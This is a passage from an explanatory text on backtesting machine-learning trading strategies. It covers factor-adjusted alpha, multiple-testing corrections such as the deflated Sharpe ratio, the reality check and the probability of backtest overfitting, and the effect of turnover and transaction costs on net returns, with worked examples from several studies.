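For the 12-month market-timing model, the momentum explanation is better supported, since two simple rules account for most of the alpha and scrambled predictors do as well as real ones. The general theory could still hold where there is more data or a stronger signal. Nagel agrees that with a very long training sample the method would behave sensibly, because it would find past periods that resembled the present. In *Machine Learning*, even AQR, the investment firm where Kelly works, calls the gains from complex market-timing models "real but modest".

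Simple rules can also beat large models. In *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained 16 types of neural network on 15 years of daily futures data. Several widely used types did worse than a linear model that used only the latest value of each input, although the best networks beat it.

### Regression on known factors

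A researcher can apply Nagel's test to any strategy. The first step is to list the simple rules that the model might be imitating, given its inputs. A stock-ranking model that sees past returns may have rediscovered momentum, and one that sees company accounts may be buying cheap or profitable companies. The researcher then builds a portfolio for each rule, called a factor, and regresses the strategy's returns on them:

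strategy return = α + b₁·(market) + b₂·(factor 1) + b₃·(factor 2) + … + error.

The intercept α is the average return that the factors don't explain. The factor portfolios should use the same stocks, dates and trading delay as the strategy. If the strategy trades a day after its signal and the factor portfolios trade without that delay, the comparison is unfair to the strategy. The strategy and factor returns should also both be before costs or both be after costs.

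Suppose the example strategy has no exposure to the market but has a correlation of 0.5 with a momentum portfolio, which buys the past year's winners and shorts its losers. The momentum portfolio returned 4% a year over the test period with 10% volatility. The strategy's slope on momentum is 0.5, so momentum explains 2 of its 8 percentage points of annual return. Alpha is 6%, the unexplained volatility is 8.7%, and the information ratio is 0.69. Over 16 years, that gives a t-statistic of 2.8, down from 3.2 before adjusting for momentum.

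The strategy still earns 8% before costs, but only 6% is beyond what an investor could get from a rule that takes one line of code. For an investor who already holds the momentum portfolio, adding the strategy in the best proportion would raise the Sharpe ratio from 0.4 to √(0.4² + 0.69²), or 0.8.

The estimated alpha depends on which factors the regression includes, because the return from a missing factor is counted as alpha. A regression with fixed slopes can also miss a strategy that moves in and out of momentum over time. The researcher can check further by running the simple rule through the same walk-forward test as the model, and by retraining the model without the inputs the rule uses. The t-statistic of 2.8 also assumes that the researcher tested only one model.

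## Correcting for the number of models tried

Most researchers try more than one model. The designer of the example strategy might compare three learning algorithms, several sets of inputs and a few portfolio rules, run a walk-forward test of each combination and keep the one with the best record. Each model trains only on data from before the period it forecasts. But if the designer chooses between the models by their returns in 2010–2025, those returns become part of the data used to fit the strategy.

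Each model's record over those 16 years reflects both skill and luck. Picking the best record favours lucky models, and the luck doesn't carry over to later years. This selection bias occurs even when all the models are good, because the winner usually had better luck than the rest.

Nikolopoulos simulated a researcher who tests 100 strategies on pure noise and keeps the one whose average return is furthest from zero. Over 1,000 simulations, the absolute value of the chosen strategy's t-statistic averaged 2.79 on the data used to choose it, and the result was significant 99.9% of the time. On later data, the average was 0.82, about the same as for any strategy without skill. When the researcher tested 1,000 strategies, the averages were 3.48 and 0.80.

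### The best of many trials without skill

Suppose K strategies have no skill and their returns are independent. Each t-statistic is then roughly a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one draw falls below x, so the probability that all K do is Φ(x)^K. When K is large, the highest draw approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, the usual limit for the maximum of many normal draws. It has

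- location a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K), the level that one draw in K exceeds;
- scale b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(K·e)) − a, where e is about 2.718;
- mean a + γb, where γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant).

Substituting a and b into the mean gives the formula in Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*:

expected best t-statistic = (1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(K·e)).

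For K = 100, this is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or 2.53. Dividing by the square root of the number of years gives an annual Sharpe ratio, which is 0.63 over 16 years.

| Independent trials | Expected best t-statistic | Sharpe ratio over 5 years | Sharpe ratio over 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.81 |

The simulated average of 2.79 is higher than 2.53 because that researcher could also reverse a strategy that reliably lost money, which doubles the number of chances.

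The example strategy's Sharpe ratio of 0.8 is about the expected best among 800 independent strategies without skill. Luck produces high Sharpe ratios much more easily in short histories. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio reaches 1 after 45 independent trials. The expected best rises slowly with the number of trials, though, so a rough count is usually good enough. Doubling the trials from 100 to 200 raises the expected best over 16 years only from 0.63 to 0.69.

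### Trials that resemble each other

Most searches try variations on one idea, and their returns are correlated. If every pair of trials has correlation ρ, each t-statistic can be written as

t(k) = √ρ·F + √(1 − ρ)·e(k),

where F is luck that all the trials share and e(k) is luck specific to trial k. Picking the best trial can't improve F, because F is the same for all of them. The expected best therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 the factor is one half, so the best of 100 trials has an expected t-statistic of 1.27, about the same as the best of six independent trials.

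Nikolopoulos estimates the effective number of trials among K trials by dividing K² by the sum of all the squared entries in their K × K correlation matrix. The result is K if the trials are independent and 1 if they are identical. In simulations with 500 strategies arranged in 25 groups of near-identical copies, the estimate was 25, which gave a predicted average for the winning strategy of 2.31, close to the actual 2.26.

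The estimated effective number of trials can be much too low when the trials are similar but not identical. For the 100 trials with correlation 0.75, the estimate is 1.8 instead of 6. In one simulation, 500 strategies with a correlation of 0.8 had an estimated effective number of 1.6. The winner's predicted score was 1.01, but its actual score averaged 2.07. Tuning boosted trees over 400 settings gave an effective number of only 2.9, yet the winner was significant on the selection data in 88% of simulations.

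Another approach is to cluster trials with similar returns and count the clusters, as *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) does.

### The reality check

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, avoids estimating an effective number. It asks how good the best trial would look if none of them had any advantage over a benchmark:

1. For each trial, subtract the benchmark's return from the trial's return on every date, and average the differences. Multiply the average by √T, where T is the number of dates, and record the largest result across the trials.
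2. Create an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement. Use the same dates for every trial, which preserves the correlations between them.
3. Recalculate each trial's average difference and subtract its original average. This sets every trial's true advantage to zero.
4. Record the largest result as in step 1, and repeat steps 2–4 at least 1,000 times.
5. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest result is at least as high as the actual one.

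In 2005, Peter Hansen refined White's test into the test of superior predictive ability (*On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, 2026). Hansen divides each trial's average by its standard error so that a very volatile trial doesn't dominate the maximum. White's version treats even hopeless trials as if they were as good as the benchmark, so adding bad strategies makes it harder for a good one to pass. Hansen's version leaves clearly inferior trials with a negative average in the artificial histories, so they rarely affect the result.

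Suppose the example's designer tried 100 versions and kept the daily returns of each. The table shows roughly what p-values to expect if t-statistics are normally distributed:

| Test of the best version | If the 100 trials are independent | If they have correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| All returns (t = 3.2) | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| Returns beyond momentum (t = 2.8) | 23% | 4% |

The strength of the evidence that the strategy adds anything to momentum therefore depends on how similar the discarded versions were. The record shows a return of 8% a year before costs and a Sharpe ratio of 0.8, but the designer should expect both to be lower in future.

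*Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) calculates a confidence interval for the winner's true Sharpe ratio, which these tests don't estimate. The interval accounts for the winner having been chosen because its measured ratio was the highest.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A researcher who has only the winner's returns and a count of the trials can use the method of Bailey and López de Prado (2014), *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. It compares the winner with the best ratio that luck would be expected to produce, and also adjusts for returns that aren't normally distributed:

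deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (S − S₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃·S + (g₄ − 1)·S²/4) ).

Here S is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. Skewness g₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis g₄ is high when extreme returns are common. The threshold S₀ is the expected best t-statistic from the formula above, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials.

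For 100 independent trials over 16 years, S₀ is 0.63 a year. The example strategy's Sharpe ratio is 0.17 higher, with a standard error of 0.25, so its deflated Sharpe ratio is about Φ(0.67), or 0.75. This is well below the usual threshold of 0.95. With daily returns, moderate skewness and kurtosis barely change the result.

A deflated ratio of 40% means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would do worse than the tested strategy 40% of the time. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* misreads it as a 40% chance that the strategy's true ratio is above zero. The method is also stricter than the reality check for independent trials, because its formula uses the sampling error of a single ratio, and the best of 100 ratios varies much less than that. In the example, 1 − 0.75 gives 25%, compared with the reality check's p-value of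 6.6%.

*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applied the deflated ratio to a strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best of 901 versions had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated ratio of 0.423, so luck could easily explain its performance. Its Sharpe ratio did not beat the threshold expected from luck alone, even though that threshold was low. If the versions had been independent, a threshold that low would have required more than 100 years of data, so they were probably close variants.

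A short test can raise the threshold above what any realistic strategy could reach. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials and had 139 test days, which gave a threshold Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year. The count may also have been too high, since the strategies were preregistered (fixed in writing before the test) and most of the other trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. If the earlier trials never used the test days, only the preregistered strategies should count.

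Some investors halve every backtested Sharpe ratio as a rule of thumb, according to a CFA Institute (2016) summary of work by Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* instead reduces low ratios more than high ones. One of its methods multiplies the p-value by the number of trials and converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio. With 100 trials and 16 years of data, this method cuts a ratio of 1.2 by 21% to 0.94, a ratio of 0.8 by 54% to 0.37, and a ratio of 0.6 to zero.

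### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the selection process instead of the winning strategy. They ask how often the best trial in one half of the data turns out to be worse than average in the other half:

1. Put the returns in a table with a row for each date and a column for each trial.
2. Divide the rows into an even number S of consecutive blocks of equal length.
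3. Form every split that puts half the blocks in a selection set and the other half in a test set. With S = 16 there are 12,870 splits.
4. For each split, find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio in the selection set and its rank among all the trials in the test set.
5. Count the share of splits in which this winner ranks below the median in the test set. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

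For the example strategy, each of the 16 blocks would be one test year. The procedure only rearranges returns the researcher has already recorded, so unlike combinatorial purged cross-validation, it doesn't retrain any models.

If no trial has any skill, the chosen trial ranks below the median in about 50% of test sets on average. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when this share is above 5%. In one of their examples it was 74%, and the chosen trial lost money in 78% of the test sets. For a real investment strategy, the chosen trial ranked below the median in 4% of test sets and lost money in 3%.

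A high probability doesn't always mean a strategy is bad. If all 100 versions in the example were equally profitable, their ranks would be random and the probability would be about 50%, even though an investor could safely pick any of them. A low probability can also mislead. A version that uses future data will win in both halves of every split, and adding obviously bad trials makes it easier for the winner to finish above the median.

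*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* used the probability of overfitting to reject overfitted trading agents. In May and June 2022, agents with a lower probability earned higher returns. The result fits the theory, but the test covered only two months, during which cryptocurrency prices crashed twice.

### When nobody recorded the trials

| Method | What the researcher needs |
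|---|---|
| Reality check and Hansen's test | Returns of every trial and of the benchmark |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The winner's returns, the number of independent trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | Returns of every trial |

Leaving out failed trials makes all three methods too lenient. If only the winner's returns were kept, the reality check and the probability of overfitting cannot be calculated. The deflated ratio can still be calculated with an assumed number of trials, but the result then depends on that assumption.

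One way around this is to calculate how many independent trials it would take for luck to explain the result. For the example strategy, it would take about 800. That is somewhat reassuring if the researcher remembers trying only a few dozen versions, but an automatic search left running overnight could have tried that many.

Even an honest count of the models tried leaves out those tried by other people. A designer who includes momentum as an input has benefited from decades of research in which many other patterns failed. Nikolopoulos argues that in machine learning the true number of trials is often hidden in the search process or effectively infinite, which is a reason to test the process itself.

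### The falsification audit

The audit that Nikolopoulos proposed in April 2026 runs the whole research workflow on synthetic data that contain no genuine opportunity to profit:

1. Fix every step of the workflow, including data preparation, tuning, the choice of model and the timing of trades.
2. Simulate many return histories in each of five environments: independent random returns, returns that switch between calm and volatile periods, returns whose volatility clusters gradually, returns driven by a common factor that averages zero, and prices with the bid-ask bounce described earlier.
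3. Run the workflow on each history and record the t-statistic of its walk-forward profit.
4. Reject the workflow if the profit in any environment is too large to be chance. Testing each environment at the 1% level keeps the overall rate of false rejections to about 5%.
5. If the workflow passes, run it on real data and compare the winner's t-statistic in the selection period with its t-statistic afterwards.

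The simulations included workflows with known faults. The table gives the percentage of histories in which each one found a significant result:

| Workflow | Random returns, selection data | Random returns, walk-forward | Bid-ask bounce, walk-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random signal | 6.0 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Best of 100 random signals | 99.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Bet against the previous day's move | 5.6 | 4.1 | 100 |
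| Use of the next day's return | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The audit detects the use of future data in every environment, but it detects the bet on reversals only in the one where recorded prices bounce. The search over 100 signals passes because it selects the winner using separate, earlier data. If a researcher instead selects the winner by its walk-forward record, the workflow in step 1 has to include that selection, or the audit won't detect it.

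The method can also miss real patterns, particularly rare ones. Nikolopoulos simulated returns that partly continued the previous day's move, but only after large moves. When 10% of the move carried over after moves of more than one standard deviation, the method detected the pattern in 64% of simulations. When 5% carried over after moves of more than three standard deviations, it detected the pattern in 4.8% of simulations, no more often than expected by chance.

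In another simulation, prices contained a real, persistent trend with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, and 395 of 1,000 paths (39.5%) passed the walk-forward screen for significant profit. Because the trend was real, 39.5% is the screen's detection rate, not its false-positive rate. Without a trend, about 2.5% of paths would have passed.

The paper's case studies give little support for its abstract, which states that they confirm that many apparent findings are artefacts. A deep learning model for the US market showed no significant profit that could have been an artefact. A portfolio strategy kept most of its significance after adjustment for known factors. In a volatility forecast, randomly shuffled validation gave almost the same R² as a test in date order. The simulations are better evidence for the audit, since they show which faults it can detect.

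### Performance after the backtest

The company Quantopian ran a website where users could write and backtest trading algorithms. It stored the algorithms, so its researchers could later run them on data that hadn't existed when users wrote them. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for 888 algorithms with at least six months of new data. Sharpe ratios in the backtests explained less than 2.5% of the variation in Sharpe ratios on the new data.

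Noise in the later data could explain most of the weakness of this relationship, because six months is a very short test. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing every true ratio would explain only about 11% of the variation in the results.

The study also found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. This is better evidence of overfitting than the previous result because noise in the later data would not cause that pattern, though users may also have run more backtests on weaker ideas.

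McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that published studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with their returns in the original sample, portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% less after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, since some investors may have learned of a predictor before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research.

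Other results in the study support that explanation. Returns stayed higher for predictors concentrated in stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where investors would find it harder to remove the pattern. But the split between the two causes is uncertain. In a May 2013 draft by McLean and Pontiff of 82 predictors, the declines were only about 10% and 35%, and the 10% was not statistically significant.

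### The dispute over published predictors

Harvey, Liu and Heqing Zhu argued in 2016 that most claimed discoveries in this field are probably false. Harvey (2015), in *Lucky Factors*, counted more than 300 published factors and thousands of attempts. About 5% of useless predictors reach a t-statistic of 1.96 in absolute value by chance. If researchers had tried 3,000 useless predictors, about 150 would have looked significant, which is about half the number of published factors. Harvey, Liu and Zhu therefore proposed requiring a t-statistic above 3.0 for a new factor, which only about eight of the 3,000 would reach.

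In 2020, Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang found that 65% of 452 anomalies fell short of even the ordinary t-statistic threshold of 1.96 when they limited the influence of very small companies.

Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. They rebuilt 153 factors in data from 93 countries and found that most replicated, at a rate of about 82% in the US. They adjusted returns for market exposure, which helps factors that buy low-risk stocks, and excluded factors that the original studies had not found significant.

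The two sides also disagree about what a large number of tests implies. In a standard correction for multiple testing, every extra test makes each result less convincing. Jensen and colleagues use a Bayesian model, which estimates all the factors together and pulls each estimate towards zero and towards the estimates for similar factors. In this model, if many related factors work, the evidence for each one strengthens the evidence for the others. This is reasonable when the factors have a common cause, but it requires an assumption about the predictors that failed and were never published.

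Returns after the original samples ended support Jensen and colleagues' view that the patterns were real. The average return of published predictors fell by 26%, and it should have fallen by far more if they were mostly luck. However, many of the predictors could still be false if some strong ones kept the average up. The median anomaly earned only 7 bp a month among large stocks after 2005, which suggests that even a real pattern may be too small to trade.

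The stricter threshold is still sensible for someone designing a new strategy. The versions they discarded haven't been published in journals or tested in other countries, and nothing is known about how those versions would perform later.

### Trial logs, preregistration and the final test

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording trials as they go. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which studies trading strategies discovered by language models, uses software to log every distinct strategy the search evaluates, including each refinement. It then computes the deflated Sharpe ratio using the logged number of trials instead of the researcher's estimate. A useful log also stores each trial's daily returns, settings and data version. It should include abandoned runs, because a researcher who stops after seeing a poor result has still made a choice based on the data.

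Preregistration limits the researcher's choices before the test begins. The researcher publishes the model, data, trading rule, test period and measure of success with a date that others can verify. This works best when the test uses future returns. With historical data, nobody can prove that the researcher hadn't already looked at the results, and anyone designing a strategy today knows that markets crashed in 2008 and 2020.

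*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* describes how the researchers Leinweber and Sisk got around this problem. They presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its performance on new data six months later.

The alternative is to test just once on the held-back final period described earlier. If those data played no part in any earlier choice, the number of earlier trials doesn't matter. In Nikolopoulos's simulations, the winning model's average result on later data was about the same whether it had outperformed 10 others or 1,000. Bailey and colleagues object that such a test ignores the number of earlier trials. Their objection applies if the researcher keeps returning to the same data, since after 20 independent attempts a strategy without skill has a 40% chance of at least one significant profit.

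The designer of the example strategy has already used every year of data to 2025, so a final test has to wait for new returns. If the true Sharpe ratio is 0.8, a test on three years of new returns would have only about a 28% chance of giving a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 12 years of returns.

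## From gross to net returns: turnover and break-even cost

The example strategy's 8% a year is still a gross return. To collect it, an investor would have had to adjust a long-short portfolio every week for 16 years and pay for each trade. Even a model with real skill loses money if its forecasts change so often that trading costs exceed the gross return.

### What investors pay

Some costs arise with every trade:

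- **Commissions and fees** go to brokers, exchanges and clearing houses.
- **Half the bid-ask spread** is the cost of trading at the bid or the ask instead of midway between them. In the earlier example, with prices of $99.95 and $100.05, it comes to 5 bp per trade.
- **Taxes on trades** vary by country. The UK charges 0.5% on most share purchases, and China charges 0.05% on sales.

Other costs build up for as long as a position is open. A short seller pays a borrowing fee, quoted as an annual percentage of the value of the borrowed shares. The fee is small for most large companies and much higher for shares that are hard to borrow. Rahimikia and colleagues cite 2002 work by Gene D'Avolio showing that lenders can demand their shares back, and that borrowing problems are most common in small, rarely traded stocks. Investors who borrow money to hold larger positions pay interest on the loan.

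Large orders also move the price against the trader, and this cost grows with the size of the order. The next section covers it. The calculations here assume a fixed cost per dollar traded.

### Counting the trades

Turnover is the value traded in a period divided by capital. Let w be an asset's weight, meaning the value of the position divided by capital, with a minus sign for short positions. The net return for a period is then calculated as follows:

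1. Let the old weights drift. If the asset returns r and the whole portfolio returns R, the weight just before trading is w(1 + r)/(1 + R).
2. Take the absolute difference between each drifted weight and the new target weight. Include assets that are entering or leaving the portfolio.
3. Add up the differences across both legs to get turnover.
4. Multiply turnover by the cost per dollar traded.
5. Subtract the result from the gross return, along with any borrowing fees and interest.

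Suppose a stock has a weight of 2% and rises 10% while the portfolio as a whole is flat, so its weight drifts to 2.2%. Returning it to 2% means selling 0.2% of capital, and dropping it means selling 2.2%. Moving it to the short leg at −2% means selling 4.2%, because the investor has to sell the whole holding and then sell borrowed shares worth another 2%.

Many backtests skip the first step and compare the new targets with the old ones. A portfolio that always held the same 100 stocks at equal weights would appear never to trade, even though it has to trim the winners and top up the losers. If each stock typically moves 3% a week relative to the rest of its leg, these trades total about 6% of capital a week, or three times capital a year. The omission matters less for a strategy that replaces much of its portfolio every week.

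The break-even cost is the cost per dollar traded at which the mean net return is zero:

break-even cost = (annual gross return − annual borrowing fees and interest) / annual turnover.

### The example strategy after costs

Suppose the example strategy replaces 40% of each leg every week. For every $1 of capital, it sells 40 cents of stock on the long leg and buys 40 cents of new stock. On the short leg, it buys back 40 cents of stock and sells short another 40 cents. It therefore trades $1.60 a week, or 83.2 times capital a year, ignoring drift. At an assumed cost of 10 bp per dollar traded, trading costs 8.3% of capital a year.

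The original backtest reported a gross return of 12%. Costs alone would have cut this to 3.7%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 and a t-statistic of about 1.5 over the 16 test years. The break-even cost was 12%/83.2, or 14.4 bp. After the corrections in earlier sections, the gross return is 8% and the break-even cost is only 9.6 bp, so at 10 bp the strategy loses money:

| Cost per dollar traded | Annual cost | Original backtest: net return | Sharpe ratio | Corrected backtest: net return | Sharpe ratio |
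|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bp | 0.0% | 12.0% | 1.20 | 8.0% | 0.80 |
| 5 bp | 4.2% | 7.8% | 0.78 | 3.8% | 0.38 |
| 10 bp | 8.3% | 3.7% | 0.37 | −0.3% | −0.03 |
| 15 bp | 12.5% | −0.5% | −0.05 | −4.5% | −0.45 |

Volatility stays at about 10% because the cost is nearly the same every week. A borrowing fee of 0.4% a year on the short leg would lower the corrected break-even cost from 9.6 to 9.1 bp.

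### Mistakes that halve the bill

A one-way cost is the cost of a single purchase or sale, and a round-trip cost covers both. Replacing a holding takes two trades. A researcher can therefore multiply the share of the portfolio replaced by the round-trip cost, or the total value traded by the one-way cost. Mixing the two gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of two:

| Calculation for the corrected strategy | Annual cost | Apparent net return |
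|---|---|---|
| Correct: all trades at 10 bp one-way | 8.3% | −0.3% |
| The 40% replaced on each leg, at 10 bp | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| All trades on the long leg only, at 10 bp | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| The 40% replaced on the long leg only, at 10 bp | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| All trades at the round-trip cost of 20 bp | 16.6% | −8.6% |

Dividing the value traded by the $2 of positions instead of the $1 of capital also halves the estimated cost, if returns are still measured against capital. Readers can't tell from a statement such as "turnover was 40% a week and costs were 10 bp" whether any of these mistakes was made.

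### A candlestick-chart model

Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?*, trained an image-recognition network on price charts of 1,707 Chinese stocks. Every five trading days from 2021 to 2025, their long-short portfolio bought the tenth of stocks that the network considered most likely to rise and sold short the tenth it considered least likely to. They also tested the purchases alone:

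| One-way cost | Long-short: annual return | Sharpe ratio | Long-only: annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bp | 38% | 3.37 | 31% | 1.40 |
| 5 bp | 28% | 2.48 | 26% | 1.17 |
| 10 bp | 18% | 1.59 | 21% | 0.95 |
| 15 bp | 8% | 0.69 | 16% | 0.73 |
| Break-even | 18.9 bp | | 31.4 bp | |

Liu and Zheng assumed that the investor sells everything and builds a new portfolio at each rebalancing. The long-short portfolio therefore trades four times its capital at each rebalancing, about 50 times a year, so every 5 bp of cost lowers its annual return by 10 percentage points. The long-only portfolio trades half as much. At a cost of 15 bp, its Sharpe ratio is slightly higher than that of the long-short portfolio, although before costs it was less than half as high.

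The assumption overstates costs, because stocks that stay in the portfolio don't have to be sold. It can also change which strategy looks best. A simple rule that bought the past month's losers and shorted its winners earned 31% gross with monthly turnover of 391%, while the network earned 38% with turnover of 676%. The network has the higher break-even cost if we assume both strategies rebuild their whole portfolios, but if we count only the trades each strategy needs, the simple rule's break-even cost is about 40% higher than the network's. The network still has a much higher gross Sharpe ratio, 3.37 against 1.36.

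The cost levels may be too low. Liu and Zheng calculate that tax and transfer fees alone averaged about 2.6 bp per trade at the end of the sample, and about 5 bp before China cut its tax on share sales in August 2023. The 5 bp scenario therefore leaves little or nothing for the spread. Chinese shares trade in steps of 0.01 yuan, so a 10-yuan share has a spread of at least 10 bp, which adds at least 5 bp to the cost of each trade. The long-short figures also leave out borrowing fees. Since short selling is difficult in China, Liu and Zheng consider the long-only portfolio the more realistic test.

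Some of those purchases may have been impossible too, because Chinese exchanges limit daily price rises and a stock at its limit often has no sellers. Liu and Zheng tested the effect by excluding stocks that had risen more than 9% on the day the portfolio was formed. At a transaction cost of 10 bp, long-only portfolios of about 10 to 170 stocks still earned 18–21% a year.

### TradingMoE

In *TradingMoE*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a trading system built on a language model. On each of 138 days in the second half of 2023, the system took up to five long or short positions among 33 US stocks, trading about 1.3 times its capital a day. Its total return was 49% at a one-way cost of 5 bp, 36% at 10 bp and zero at roughly 28 bp. Its two strongest active rivals, a boosted-tree model and the general language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, broke even at 13–14 bp.

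The simulation counts only each stock's return from open to close. An investor could earn that return only by buying at the open and selling at the close. But Zhou and colleagues charge only for changes in target weights from one day to the next, so a position that stays the same costs nothing. Since the positions never add up to more than the capital, opening and closing them all would mean trading at most twice the capital each day. Charging for those trades would put the break-even cost between 18 and 28 bp. If positions were held overnight instead, the backtest should include the overnight returns. The simulation also leaves out borrowing fees and any difference between the expected and actual trading price.

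TradingMoE's break-even cost of 28 bp is based on its gross return in 2023, which may be inflated. The underlying language model was released in 2026, so it may have memorised stock prices from 2023. The Sharpe ratio of 5.1 is also about twice the highest believable value given earlier. TradingMoE again beat the selected rivals in a three-month trial with simulated money after the model's release. That result supports its ranking but does not confirm the break-even cost.

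### Quantum and classical rankers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, used eleven models to rank 2,000 Tokyo stocks every day. Some models included a simulated quantum circuit, and others were ordinary neural networks or boosted trees. The portfolios were long the top 200 stocks and short the bottom 200, with 34% to 72% of each leg replaced each day.

Over 500 test days, ten of the eleven models lost money before costs, so they have no positive break-even cost. The other, a transformer, broke even at a round-trip cost of 0.49 bp. That is about 0.25 bp per dollar traded, the figure comparable with those from the other two studies.

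Chen and colleagues also show how averaging can hide such a result. They ran each model in four test periods with five random seeds, which gave 20 results per model. The break-even costs of the individual results average 1.6 to 5.0 bp, depending on the model, but this average includes only the 9 to 12 results that were profitable before costs.

Suppose a model gains 4% in one period and loses 6% in the next, trading 100 times capital in each. The first period has a break-even cost of 4 bp and the second has none. Averaging over only the profitable periods therefore gives 4 bp, even though an investor who traded through both lost 2% before costs. The correct method is to divide total gross return by total turnover.

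The researchers repeated the test on 2,000 US stocks with nine of the models, and all nine lost money before costs. They also re-examined a quantum model from their earlier paper, which had reported only 22 test days. Over 241 days, the model had a gross Sharpe ratio of 1.80 and broke even at a round-trip cost of 7.4 bp, or 3.7 bp per dollar traded.

### Why one flat cost misleads

Applying the same cost to every asset favours strategies that trade assets with high transaction costs. In the latest version of their study, from November 2026, Rahimikia and colleagues split their US results by company size. When the boosted-tree model described earlier used 512 days of past returns, it had a gross Sharpe ratio of 12.69 and an annual return of 126% among the smallest quarter of stocks, compared with 0.16 and 1.4% among the largest quarter.

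If each portfolio held positions equal to its capital and replaced all of them daily, it would trade 504 times its capital a year. The break-even cost would then be about 25 bp for the small stocks and 0.3 bp for the large ones. With an assumed flat cost of 10 bp, the small-stock strategy would appear to make a profit of 76% a year. But half the spread on very small stocks is often more than 25 bp, so the whole profit could come from assuming too low a cost.

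Rahimikia and colleagues describe the same pattern in Jingwen Jiang, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu's 2023 study of stock charts. A weekly strategy had a gross Sharpe ratio of 7.15 with equal weights across all stocks, but only 1.02 among the largest 500. Rahimikia and colleagues also applied costs to their pretrained time-series models and the conventional ones. Some models still had a positive Sharpe ratio at 20 bp or with mixed costs, but every model in their cost tables had a negative ratio at 40 bp.

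Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, differ just as widely. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues give each contract its own cost in their formula for net returns, and calculate a separate break-even cost for each. These are some of the results for their best network:

| Futures contract | Gross annual return | Annual turnover | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
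| Lumber | 24.9% | 81 | 30.8 bp |
| S&P 500 | 8.0% | 107 | 7.4 bp |
| German 10-year government bond | 7.8% | 292 | 2.7 bp |
| UK government bond | 5.5% | 282 | 1.9 bp |
| Gold | 1.8% | 120 | 1.5 bp |

The S&P 500 and German bond strategies earned nearly the same gross return, but the bond strategy traded almost three times as much. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues put the usual cost of trading these futures at about 1 bp or less. At that cost all five strategies would be profitable, although lumber trades so thinly that its real cost is probably much higher. Anyone who assumed a flat cost of 5 bp would reject the two bond strategies, which may well be profitable, and accept the lumber strategy even though it may lose money after costs.

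For whole portfolios, Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues report that the same network ranks first at every cost up to 5 bp, but their table is hard to reconcile with this. Dividing the network's annual return of 24.0% by its turnover of 967 gives a break-even cost of 2.5 bp. The slowest-trading model, which returned 3.8% with turnover of 36, would break even at 10.5 bp and should overtake the network well before costs reach 5 bp. The discrepancy may arise because the return and turnover figures are based on different amounts of borrowing, in which case dividing one by the other doesn't give a break-even cost.

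Zhou and colleagues assumed the same 5 bp trading cost for cryptocurrencies as for US stocks. In their simulation for 2025, the system traded ten cryptocurrencies and returned 74%, with turnover of about 392 times capital. An extra 5 bp per trade would have cut the return to about 43%. Small customers of large exchanges can pay 10 bp in fees alone, and the simulation also leaves out the cost of borrowing coins to sell short.

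Costs also change over time. China halved its trading tax overnight, and spreads usually widen in a crisis, when a forecasting model may also trade more. The most accurate approach is to charge each trade half the asset's spread at the time, plus the fees and taxes then in force. If past spreads aren't available, a researcher can at least use separate estimates for large and small stocks and for calm and volatile periods.

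### Showing the whole curve

Even a careful estimate won't suit every reader, because a large fund and a private investor pay different prices for the same trade. A graph of the net Sharpe ratio against cost lets both find their own result. With fixed turnover and nearly constant costs, the graph is a straight line:

net Sharpe ratio = gross Sharpe ratio − cost × annual turnover / volatility.

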